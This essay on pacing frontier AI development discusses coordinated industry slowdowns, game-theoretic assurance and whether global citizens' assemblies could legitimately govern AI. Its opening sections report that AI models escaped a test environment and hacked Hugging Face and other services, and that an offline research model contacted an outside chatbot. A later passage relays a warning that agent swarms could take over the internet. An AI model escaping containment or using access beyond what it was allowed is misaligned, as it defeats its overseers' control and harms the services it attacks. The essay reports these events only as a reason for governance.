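A state can make its own developers delay a model, but it can't always make foreign developers wait, and fear of falling behind them may stop it from acting. Companies also fear falling behind their rivals. In 2026 many of the people who build frontier AI said they wanted a way to slow down together. Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argued that a global citizens' assembly could help them do so.

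### Calls to slow down

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development. The statement didn't commit anyone to slowing down. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Until then, a researcher who wanted to slow down may not have known how many people at rival companies agreed.

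OpenAI soon slowed down on its own. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports a second pause in September, after a research model that was meant to be offline contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI needed nobody's agreement for either pause, but Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wanted tools for coordinating such decisions "across labs and across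 countries".

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly and proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and would give the public more time to deliberate. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal.

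In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone preserves the leader's advantage. Amodei may be right about the danger, but other people should check the terms he proposes.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into principles for legislation. The most specific is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development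 altogether infeasible and undesirable.

### Delays measured in days

These measures would probably cause only a very short delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The table combines their results, which assume that companies apply the waiting periods to every new frontier model.

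| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |

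The delays are short because research doesn't stop. While the newest model is on hold, researchers use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is a little too low, and all of these estimates are very uncertain. Both sets of results come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other.

Even the longest delay in the table is only about as long as organisers need to prepare an assembly before its members meet. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to agree to slow down. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race to China.

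Amodei relies more on America's lead itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer as saying that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. So the two men disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. America can slow down without trusting anyone if a few months are enough, but if the research needs years, somebody has to find a way for the two countries to trust each other.

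### Assurance and the stag hunt

Landemore and Tang describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between America and China. The two are linked because companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if America slowed down. An agreement between the two countries would remove that argument.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the stag would then escape. Every hunter would rather share the stag, and goes after the hare only when he doubts that the others will stay. Many people would instead call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

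If frontier AI is like this, companies and countries will slow down without being forced, as long as they are assured that the others are slowing down too. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. Evaluators inside the companies could do the verifying, but rivals have little reason to trust people a company has hired. Landemore and Tang therefore want an independent assembly that represents humanity's diversity.

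An example with invented payoffs shows when assurance is enough. Two rivals must each choose whether to pace or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what each choice is worth to the side making it.

| Choice | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A company that thinks its rival is 50% likely to pace will race, because it expects 2.5 from racing and 2 from pacing. If its rival reasons the same way, both get 2 when they could have had 4. A trusted witness could prevent this by raising each side's estimate above two-thirds.

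Now suppose that the payoff for racing alone is 5. The expected payoff from racing is then 2 + 3*p*, so pacing would be better only if *p* were at least 2, which no probability can be. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if a witness proved beyond doubt that the rival was pacing, racing would yield 5 and pacing only 4.

Verification can help even then, provided the rivals can respond to what they learn. Suppose the payoffs accumulate evenly over ten months, and each side promises to pace until it sees the other racing. If cheating takes a month to detect, a side that cheats gets 5 for one month and 2 for the other nine, an average of 2.3. It would have averaged 4 if both sides had kept the promise. The other side averages 1.8, only slightly less than the 2 it would have got by racing from the start. A side therefore does better on average by keeping the promise than by racing from the start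 if its rival is at least 11% likely to keep the promise too.

That result depends on the honest side being able to catch up. If AI is speeding up its own development, a secret lead of one month might become permanent. In that case, it matters more how quickly the lead is detected and how quickly the honest side can restart.

The more developers there are, the harder it is to assure each one that the others will slow down. In Rousseau's story, the hunt fails if even one hunter leaves. With five developers, each would have to be about 90% likely to slow down for there to be a two-thirds chance that the other four all did. With the eleven leading American and Chinese developers, the required likelihood rises to 96%. Verification would therefore have to cover nearly every developer, including companies that have shown no interest in slowing down.

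### Companies, countries and the value of winning

One difference between the two games is what each player would do if it were certain that its rivals would slow down.

American companies might well pace too. Their executives have said so, but OpenAI's pauses are better evidence than statements because they delayed its research at what the company called great cost. Investors also don't seem to object to small delays. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its waiting period. But a delay long enough to matter would be harder to accept. Karpf mentions reports that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion, and a company that expects to win much of that has a strong reason to race alone.

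Competition law makes pacing together less attractive to companies. TechSpot links the executives' calls for a slowdown to an antitrust lawsuit. If legal risk reduced the value of pacing together from 4 to 3, a company would need to be certain that its rivals would pace too before pacing was worthwhile. A government could remove this risk by permitting an agreement, or it could require all American developers to follow the same rule. Within one country, a law can therefore provide most of the assurance that Landemore and Tang want.

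Landemore and Tang's argument matters most between the United States and China, because no government stands above them, but it also fits less well there. According to Hendrix, President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Taken literally, that means a country gains more by racing while the other slows down than it would if both slowed down, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang assume the opposite, because they think a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the country in front.

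The disagreement is partly about how dangerous the technology is. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster. If the chance of disaster is 20%, racing alone is worth 4 on average, the same as pacing together. If the chance is 40%, racing alone is worth only 3, so the game is a stag hunt again. A government that considers AI fairly safe will therefore race even against a rival it trusts. Evidence about the danger, rather than about the rival, might change its mind.

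Beijing's response is harder to predict. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which suggest that both governments see some shared danger. A hotline lets one country warn the other about an accident, but it doesn't show either country what the other is training.

### What citizens would add to inspectors

To know whether a rival has slowed its AI development, somebody has to inspect data centres, read training logs and look for hidden chips. Members of an assembly can't do any of this. If they announced that China was keeping its promise to slow down, they would only be repeating what inspectors had told them, and an American official who doubted the claim would ask to talk to the inspectors.

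Arms control has also worked without a witness everyone trusted. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites, so neither had to trust a third party. This would be harder for AI, because an inspector with access to a company's training methods could pass them to a competitor back home. A neutral inspectorate is therefore more attractive for AI than it was for missiles, but it could consist entirely of engineers rather than ordinary citizens.

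Citizens could contribute more to deciding what the inspectors should look for. An agreement to slow down has to specify how much risk is acceptable and what evidence would justify speeding up again, and engineers have no special authority on either question. If American officials set the standard, Beijing may suspect that it favours American companies, and Washington is equally likely to suspect a standard set by Chinese officials. A standard set by people chosen by lottery from across the world might be easier for both governments to accept, or at least harder to dismiss as a trick.

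An assembly could also help with unclear breaches. Suppose a developer uses 8% more compute than it promised, because a training run failed and it had to start again. Inspectors can find out how much it used and why. Whether its rivals may abandon the agreement is a question of fairness, and judging it would resemble the reviews of institutional conduct that Xiyue thinks assemblies could carry out. But the rivals would want an answer within days, so members would have to agree beforehand on which breaches warrant a warning, a penalty or an end to the agreement.

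Even an accurate and impartial report may not change what a powerful country does. In March 2003, UN nuclear inspectors told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived weapons programme in Iraq, and the United States invaded less than two weeks later. An assembly's support might have made the inspectors' findings more widely known, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the war.

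Members would also face more dangerous pressure than in a national assembly. Besides lobbyists offering dinner or a job, they could face intelligence services that read their messages or threaten their relatives. Inspectors face such threats too, but they are professionals with an organisation to protect them. A shop assistant who serves for a few months has much less protection. The assembly might therefore have to keep its members' names secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to trust the assembly.

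### Members who can't speak freely

About 17 members of a world assembly of 100 would come from China if seats followed population. The Chinese government could prevent organisers from recruiting there, or influence whom they recruited. Chinese members might also hesitate to criticise their government's AI policy if they had to go home afterwards.

Deliberation is possible in China when officials want to know what people think. In 2005 the authorities in Zeguo, a township in Zhejiang province, held a deliberative poll in which a random sample of residents ranked 30 proposed construction projects. James Fishkin helped to organise it, and the township then built the projects that the residents preferred. But asking people whether China should let foreign inspectors into its data centres might challenge the leadership in Beijing in a way that choosing between a sewage plant and a road doesn't.

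A bloc of members who couldn't vote freely would distort the result. If all 17 Chinese members opposed a proposal because their government did, it would need the support of 51 of the other 83 members, or 61%, to win a majority. A two-thirds majority would require 81% of them. Secret ballots would help, although they wouldn't hide what members say in discussion. Organisers could also publish anonymous results by region and treat a proposal as approved only if it had majority support both inside and outside China. But that would give the Chinese government a veto if it could control the Chinese members' votes.

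Leaving China out would make the discussion freer, but the assembly could then do little to reassure Beijing. Chinese officials might also distrust an assembly that Western charities ran in English with mostly American witnesses, even if its members spoke freely. So an assembly might have to choose between free discussion and acceptance by both governments. It could avoid part of this problem by only recommending a tolerable level of risk, since Beijing would then need only to consider its advice. Beijing would have to trust an assembly that certified whether countries were keeping an agreement.

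### Proposals for a permanent world body

Campaigners were working on a global assembly before the calls to slow down. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes an options paper that the organisations Connected by Data, Iswe and Kiito drew up in 2024 after consulting specialists in AI and public participation. The options paper recommended connecting deliberation to institutions that can act on it, investing in deliberation on a large scale, building infrastructure for learning, and working with social movements.

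A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly began in New York that September, alongside a UN summit, with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. It took up climate change first and planned to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026. Patel directs it and Wilson runs Iswe, so neither is a neutral judge of the assembly's prospects. The governments they name as backers are useful allies, but none is home to a leading AI developer.

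Davies proposed "docking points" for public deliberation in a report from the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, universities and charities, but no government or AI developer. The report identifies the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as the two main opportunities. In July the campaign published recommendations for the next UN Dialogue. In September, as Davies and colleagues prepared for wider participation, it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Such assemblies could give a world body better evidence about what people want, but they couldn't tell a company whether its rival had stopped training.

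The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue as a place for governments and other interested groups to talk. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that representatives of governments, technology companies, universities and civil society attended the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities. A scientific panel warned that safeguards were failing to keep up with AI's capabilities. The session ended with general calls for inclusive governance and closer cooperation, none of which would oblige a developer to slow down.

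The scientific panel may be more useful to an assembly than the speeches. Its 40 independent experts took three months to write their report, according to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), an account from China's state news agency. One of them, Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that developing countries generally lack the capacity to assess AI systems and audit their safety. That is a problem for any global inspectorate, because it would have to recruit mostly from the countries it was inspecting. But because the panel already includes a Chinese expert, both Washington and Beijing might accept its briefings to an assembly.

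The next session of the Dialogue is in New York in May 2027. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet, so the session falls within that period. A full global assembly couldn't finish by then. A citizens' jury takes a little over five months including preparation, so even a small online one would have to start almost immediately. Such a jury could still give the governments in New York an answer to one narrow question, such as how long developers should stop training after a model escapes their control.

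## Judging whether people outside the assembly should accept its decisions

Governments in New York could reject a jury's advice on how long developers should stop training. But if an assembly could decide, developers, workers and patients who had never met its members would have to live with the result. Accepting a decision means treating it as binding, even if you disagree with it, and trying to change it only by lawful means, as most voters do when their party loses an election.

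### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks assemblies shouldn't have the power to bind everyone else, even if they would use it well. Her argument, set out by Lafont (2017) in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, has five steps:

1. A fair lottery produces members who think much as the public does.
2. Learning and deliberation then change the members' views, which is the point of holding an assembly.
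3. The rest of the public hasn't learned or deliberated, so by the end the members no longer think as the public does.
4. Outsiders therefore have no particular reason to expect that they would have agreed with the result, and obeying it means deferring blindly.
5. People govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws they live under, so blind deference is incompatible with democracy.

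Suppose 40% of the public wants developers to need a licence for large training runs. A fair lottery gives an assembly of 100 about 40 supporters. After several weekends of evidence and discussion, 65 members support the licence, and the assembly imposes it even though 60% of the public is still opposed. By the time they voted, the members no longer resembled the public. Lafont calls it "usurpation" to present their voice as the people's.

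Lafont rejects the argument that the members' view should count for more because it is better informed. In her view, that argument would justify too much. If good judgement gave people the right to decide, organisers could add foreign experts or exclude people with biases, as courts do when they pick juries, and the assembly would no longer need to resemble the public. It would also be hard to explain why uninformed voters should choose governments.

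In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) calls deference blind when people have no reason to expect the decision to match what they would have chosen with the relevant information. Ignorance alone doesn't make deference blind. A translator who knows nothing about copyright law can sensibly follow her union's advice because the union shares her interests. But she can't assume that an assembly's majority shares her interests, since members who heard the same evidence ended up on both sides.

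But if 65 of 100 fairly chosen members support a rule after deliberating, an outsider picked at random would have had roughly a 65% chance of supporting it too. Lafont accepts a related point from Robert Goodin, that deferring to majorities isn't blind if people do it because majority rule gives them their way most often. The 65% is an average, though, and individuals differ widely. Someone in a small religious community may know that she would side with the minority on nearly every question about AI, so the figure doesn't apply to her. The objection is therefore strongest for people who expect to lose repeatedly.

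Lafont also expects people to fight back against decisions that nobody has persuaded them to accept. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed giving control of prison sentencing to a commission that would include ordinary citizens, because politicians can exploit a single horrific crime to demand harsher sentences. Lafont replies that politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty in Europe because most Europeans have made up their minds against it. If a commission bypassed the public, politicians could reopen the question in the next campaign. A pause in AI training that only an assembly's members understood would be just as vulnerable to a politician who promised to end it.

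### An equal chance of ruling

In *The Lottocratic Mentality* (2024), Lafont and the political theorist Nadia Urbinati also distinguish an equal chance of ruling from an equal share in ruling, as Pénigaud de Mourgues explains in *The Oasis and the Mirage*, a review of the book. They argue that a lottery gives each citizen the same tiny chance of joining the few who impose their will on everyone else. In an election, all voters exercise power at once by choosing between programmes, and their choice limits what the winners can do. Unlike politicians, assembly members can't be voted out for ignoring the public.

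If an assembly approved a model that then caused a disaster, voters would have nobody to dismiss. They could punish the legislators who set up the assembly, but the legislators could reply that they hadn't made the decision. Politicians might like assemblies for this reason.

Pénigaud de Mourgues thinks the book misrepresents supporters of lotteries, since hardly anyone claims a right to be obeyed just for being typical. An assembly would have to win the public's consent by justifying its decisions. But his observations of two French conventions, on climate and on the end of life, partly support the critics. Most members of the climate convention who answered a questionnaire said they represented themselves or people like them. By the end, members distrusted the general public even more than they distrusted the government. Neither convention could make binding decisions, and he argues that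 nobody yet knows how members would behave if they could.

### Landemore's case for representation by lot

Landemore (2017) replies in *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy* that elections don't give ordinary people much power either. She applies five tests of democracy from the political scientist Robert Dahl. Elections pass the tests of inclusion and voting equality where all adults have an equal vote. She thinks they fail the other three, because voters have little direct effect on decisions, don't set the agenda and get no help in understanding the issues. In practice, usually only people with money or connections can win office.

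Hélène Landemore proposes an "open democracy" in which representatives still make decisions but can be chosen by lottery. Everyone has the same chance of serving, and members rotate, so power passes among ordinary people instead of staying with a political class. Her 2020 book *Open Democracy* adds safeguards. The public authorises the system by majority vote, although it doesn't choose the members. Members deliberate openly, and citizens who collect enough signatures can force a referendum on a law they dislike.

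This argument supports an assembly that decides, provided the public has authorised it and can overrule it. A Californian assembly would come close to meeting these conditions if voters created it through a ballot measure and could repeal its rules through another. An assembly that OpenAI set up by contract would not qualify. A world assembly couldn't qualify at present, because there is no way to hold a global vote on one.

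Lafont argues that authorisation isn't enough, because citizens who hand all political decisions to a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can later change their minds. The comparison is too harsh for an assembly with one question and a few months to answer it. But a right to overrule the assembly must be usable. If a referendum takes a year to organise and people can copy a model's weights in an afternoon, the vote will come too late to stop the copying.

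### Guerrero's lottery-chosen legislatures

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would replace elected legislatures with 20 legislatures of 450 people each, chosen by lottery, according to Greene's (2026) review of his book *Lottocracy*. Each legislature would make policy on one subject, such as trade or health care, and other assemblies would carry out the policies and coordinate the work. AI could be one of the subjects.

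Guerrero argues that people who pay little attention to policy can't tell whether their representative has served them well, so elections don't hold politicians to account, and wealthy interests can capture them. In the Rutgers interview *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, he adds that campaigns teach voters to see the other side as a caricature.

He answers the objection about accountability by separating moral answerability from voters' power to remove decision-makers, which elections combine. He thinks decision-makers should be morally answerable for what they do and that members chosen by lottery can be, but he sees much less value in the power to remove them. Greene objects that the threat of removal is often what makes officials behave responsibly, so the two may be more valuable together.

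Guerrero responds to the complaint that most people would lose their say by arguing that everyone would have roughly a 12% chance of serving during their lifetime, which he considers more meaningful than a minute chance of swinging an election. At least in a large country, that figure must include service on many more bodies than the 20 national ones. If the 9,000 members of those national bodies served three-year terms, 3,000 Americans would join each year, and over sixty years each of America's 260 million adults would have about a 1 in 1,400 chance of serving.

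Guerrero expects people to accept losing if they consider the system fair, and thinks lotteries can seem as fair as elections. Greene doubts that fairness is enough. People who lose an election can join an opposition party that criticises the government and tries to replace it. A legislature chosen by lottery has no organised opposition, and a mass movement has no obvious way to influence what it does. She worries that a society could become unstable if people lack an effective way to oppose the government.

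Choosing members by lottery also gives incomplete protection from capture. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* points out that companies could promise members lucrative jobs, just as they do with politicians. Guerrero suggests safeguards, but these might work for politicians too. The lottery's distinctive advantage is freedom from campaign donors, which Aytac stressed. But Guerrero is defending a whole system of government that no modern country has tried, so his argument gives only limited support to adding one powerful AI assembly to an elected system.

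### Assemblies that advise voters and parliaments

Lafont welcomes assemblies that inform the public without replacing it. In her view, campaigners could challenge an unjust majority by citing an assembly's result as evidence that a typical group of people changed its mind after hearing the arguments. Voters could read the assembly's reasons before a referendum. Assemblies could also explore new questions on which the public has yet to form a view, including many about frontier AI.

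She and Urbinati even accept an assembly with considerable power, as long as the public makes decisions both before and after it acts. Citizens would propose laws, an assembly would select and amend the proposals, and the whole electorate would vote on them. *Constituency Juries* (2025) proposes another supporting role, in which elected representatives would regularly account for their actions to a jury drawn by lottery from their constituency. A similar jury could question the minister responsible for frontier AI.

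An assembly's advice helps only if people notice it. Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, doubt that an assembly's arguments will spread far in a polarised society with partisan media. They suggest that busy citizens use its recommendations as trustworthy signals. People who already agree with the assembly can follow it. Those who are undecided or disagree should look at the arguments, and so should everyone if the vote was close, such as 52 to 48. Lafont finds this sensible, because people who check the arguments aren't deferring blindly.

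She worries that people with no opinion will adopt the assembly's view without examining it. Suppose 43% of voters have no view on a rule and all follow the assembly's recommendation to support it, while 65% of the other voters support it. The rule then wins 80% of the vote, which makes its opponents seem far more isolated than they are.

An advisory assembly also needs to pass on good reasons for its advice, but Pénigaud de Mourgues found that members often struggled to explain why they had changed their minds. Organisers could ask members to write down their reasons at the end of each session, before they forget.

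The table sorts the main proposals by how much power they would justify.

| Proposal | Power it supports | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Landemore's representation by lot | Deciding | Public authorisation, open deliberation and a right to force a referendum |
| Guerrero's single-issue legislatures | Deciding | Replacing elected legislatures |
| Aytac's citizen boards | Vetoing and commissioning a company's algorithms | Taking power only from companies, not from elected bodies |
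| Lafont and Urbinati's supporting role | Advising, or amending ballot measures | A final decision by voters or parliament |
| Bächtiger and Goldberg's signals | Advising | Citizens who check the arguments when they disagree |

### Farrell and Han's organised publics

Farrell and Han object to the whole direction of research on AI and democracy. They think it concentrates on small deliberating groups because random selection and deliberation appeal to engineers, who like combining many separate opinions efficiently. Researchers then treat parties, unions and social movements as outdated, even though people form many of their political views inside such groups. Losers also keep accepting democracy because they expect to bargain again and perhaps win next time, and an assembly that meets only once doesn't give them that chance.

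Their best example concerns ISAIAH, the Minnesota coalition. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while its Muslim members, some of its rural members and its Black barbershop group supported the ruling. The leaders, who had met regularly for years, stayed together after difficult discussions, and the next year they helped pass the social legislation they all wanted. Nobody had to change their mind about abortion, and they accepted the disagreement because they needed each other for other goals.

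ISAIAH is a single successful case. Farrell and Han acknowledge that strong civic groups also helped the Nazis rise in Weimar Germany. They accept that citizens' juries can play a useful supporting role, and suggest that tools such as the Habermas Machine might help organised groups find common purposes. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to making a one-off assembly the final judge. An assembly on frontier AI would be more durable if unions, churches and parties gave evidence to it, argued about its report and continued bargaining after it ended.

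### Experiments on acceptance

Researchers can test whether people actually accept an assembly's decisions, which is a question of legitimacy in the sociological sense. In an online experiment with 3,102 Belgians, published in 2023, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere compared a mini-public with decision-making by politicians alone. The mini-public tended to increase political support when the government fully adopted its recommendations, but reduced it when the government didn't adopt them. A government that expects to ignore an assembly on AI might therefore do better not to hold one.

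People also seem to support assemblies more when they expect a decision they favor. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues surveyed people in 15 western European countries and found that support for assemblies chosen by lottery was higher among those who distrusted elites, and that it increased when respondents learned that many fellow citizens shared their opinion on an issue. Support that depends on the expected result may not last if the assembly decides otherwise.

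Lafont discusses a survey by James Pow, van Dijk and Sofie Marien in which people were significantly more likely to accept an assembly's outcome if they thought its members resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for whether people liked the outcome. Respondents wanted some members to share the trait most relevant to the issue, but they also wanted people from the opposing camp. Translators would presumably want an assembly on AI and jobs to include a translator, and wouldn't be satisfied with being told that its members were ordinary citizens. Seeing members as similar appears to make people more accepting, but trusting an assembly could also make people quicker to see its members as similar.

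*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how people respond to losing. The researchers recruited 181 Americans online and asked them to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for hiring domestic workers. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them.

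The researchers varied two things. About half of the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half could explore a chart of other people's predicted support for each proposal, read about their experiences and hear recordings of them. The table gives the effect of the chart on participants who hadn't done the interview. The effect is in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary.

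| Outcome | Effect of the chart | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Said they learned about the topics | 0.93 | 0.63 to 1.23 |
| Understood the decision | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trusted the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Were willing to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Felt that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Changed their support for the policies | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

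An effect of 0.71 means a typical participant who saw the chart trusted the outcome more than about 76% of those who didn't. The figure for willingness to comply is only about 63%. The chart seems to have made losing more acceptable even though participants' views of the policies barely changed.

The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but it reduced the chart's effect on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had told their stories felt more invested and reacted worse to losing. If so, a consultation that asks a million people about their hopes for AI may raise expectations that it then disappoints. One participant admitted thinking "they must have listened" when a decision went his or her way.

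The decisions in this experiment were simulated, so nobody lost anything. The study also didn't compare an assembly with a parliament. The researchers chose which people appeared on each chart so that the predicted support matched the losing result. That was reasonable in an experiment, but a developer could use the same technique to make an unpopular decision look popular.

### Ireland's referendums

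A referendum gives people outside an assembly the chance to reject its proposal. In 2018 Irish voters backed change on abortion by almost the same majority as the citizens' assembly had. The two groups voted on different questions, so the similar percentages are partly a coincidence. The match also doesn't prove that the assembly persuaded anyone. Most voters in RTÉ's exit poll said they hadn't changed their minds in the previous five years, so the assembly may mainly have shown politicians what the public already thought.

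The losing side's reaction is better evidence of acceptance. The main campaign against the change conceded defeat the day after the vote, although it still considered abortion wrong. A few opponents challenged the result in court and lost. Opponents had been able to campaign and vote, and they could still press legislators to restrict the new law.

In March 2024, however, Irish voters rejected two amendments that followed recommendations by the assembly on gender equality. One concerned care, and the other, which 67.7% of voters rejected, would have protected families not based on marriage. The large parties had backed both. The government had again written its own wording, including a phrase about "durable relationships" that critics called unclear. But the wording may not fully explain the defeats, because almost three years had passed since the assembly finished and its supporters had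 not persuaded the public.

In both cases voters made the final decision, so if they disagreed with the assembly, the government could lose a campaign but could not impose an unwanted constitution. An assembly with the power to change the constitution would not have had this check. But referendums are slow. The one on abortion came thirteen months after the assembly's votes, which is far too long for a decision about a single AI model.

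### Lost jobs and delayed treatments

A hypothetical case shows what acceptance might require when a decision about AI leaves some people worse off. Suppose an assembly of 100 people decides that companies may replace call-centre staff with AI agents, as long as callers can always ask for a person. Most people would get slightly cheaper and quicker service, while the 1% of adults who work in call centres could lose their jobs.

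A random assembly of 100 would have no call-centre workers about 37% of the time. Even if it had one or two, the others could easily outvote them. Call-centre workers would have good reason to reject the decision if nobody had heard from them or considered how they would earn a living. If their union had questioned the experts and the assembly had answered the union's arguments in writing, they might still dislike the decision but would have less reason to dispute its legitimacy.

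An advisory assembly suits this case better than one that decides. Compensation and retraining need public money, which a parliament controls, and a union can bargain over them for years. The assembly could recommend, as the Swiss assembly did, that the companies that gain should pay. If parliament refused, the workers could see which politicians were responsible and vote against them.

Suppose a new model could help doctors diagnose a rare cancer earlier, but evaluators haven't finished testing whether it could also help someone make a virus. A rule that an assembly wrote in advance requires the developer to delay the release by 60 days. If earlier diagnosis would save two lives a day, 120 patients will die because of the delay, and neither compensation nor a review a year later can help them.

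The patients' best reason to accept the rule is that the assembly members didn't know who would lose from it when they wrote it. Any member might have turned out to be a cancer patient or the victim of an epidemic. That reason is much weaker if the members already knew which patients would have to wait. It also fails if they overlooked an easy way to reduce the harm, such as letting hospitals use the model under supervision during the delay.

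A referendum would take too long here, and so would a parliamentary debate on each model. A legislature could instead give the assembly's rule legal force in advance, and let patients appeal to a judge or regulator who could grant exceptions within days. Lafont's objection would still apply to a patient who rejected the whole trade-off. But the legislature would have authorised the rule, and voters could remove the legislators who kept it.

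### Signs that acceptance is failing

People in a democracy disagree all the time, so opposition to an assembly's decision is not in itself a sign that people have stopped accepting its right to decide. The table contrasts ordinary disagreement with signs that they have.

| Where to look | Ordinary disagreement | Failing acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' arguments | The assembly was wrong | The assembly had no right to decide |
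| Ratings of fairness | Winners and losers give similar marks | Only people who like the result call the process fair |
| Election campaigns | Parties promise to change the rule | Parties promise to ignore or abolish the assembly |
| Developers | They obey the rule while they appeal | They hide training runs or move them abroad |
| The next lottery | People on every side still volunteer | Groups that lost last time refuse to take part |

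A survey can detect some of these signs early if it starts before anyone knows the result. Suppose people on both sides of a question initially rate an assembly's fairness at 7 out of 10 on average. If the losers' average falls to 6 after the decision, they are disappointed, but if it falls to 3 while the winners' average rises to 8, most people are judging the assembly by its result.

Surveys should also ask whether people have heard of the assembly and can give one of the reasons for its decision, since people who don't know about a decision may seem to accept it until it affects them. If ratings from people on the losing side fall sharply, the legislature should take the decision back and debate it openly before giving the assembly another decision to make.
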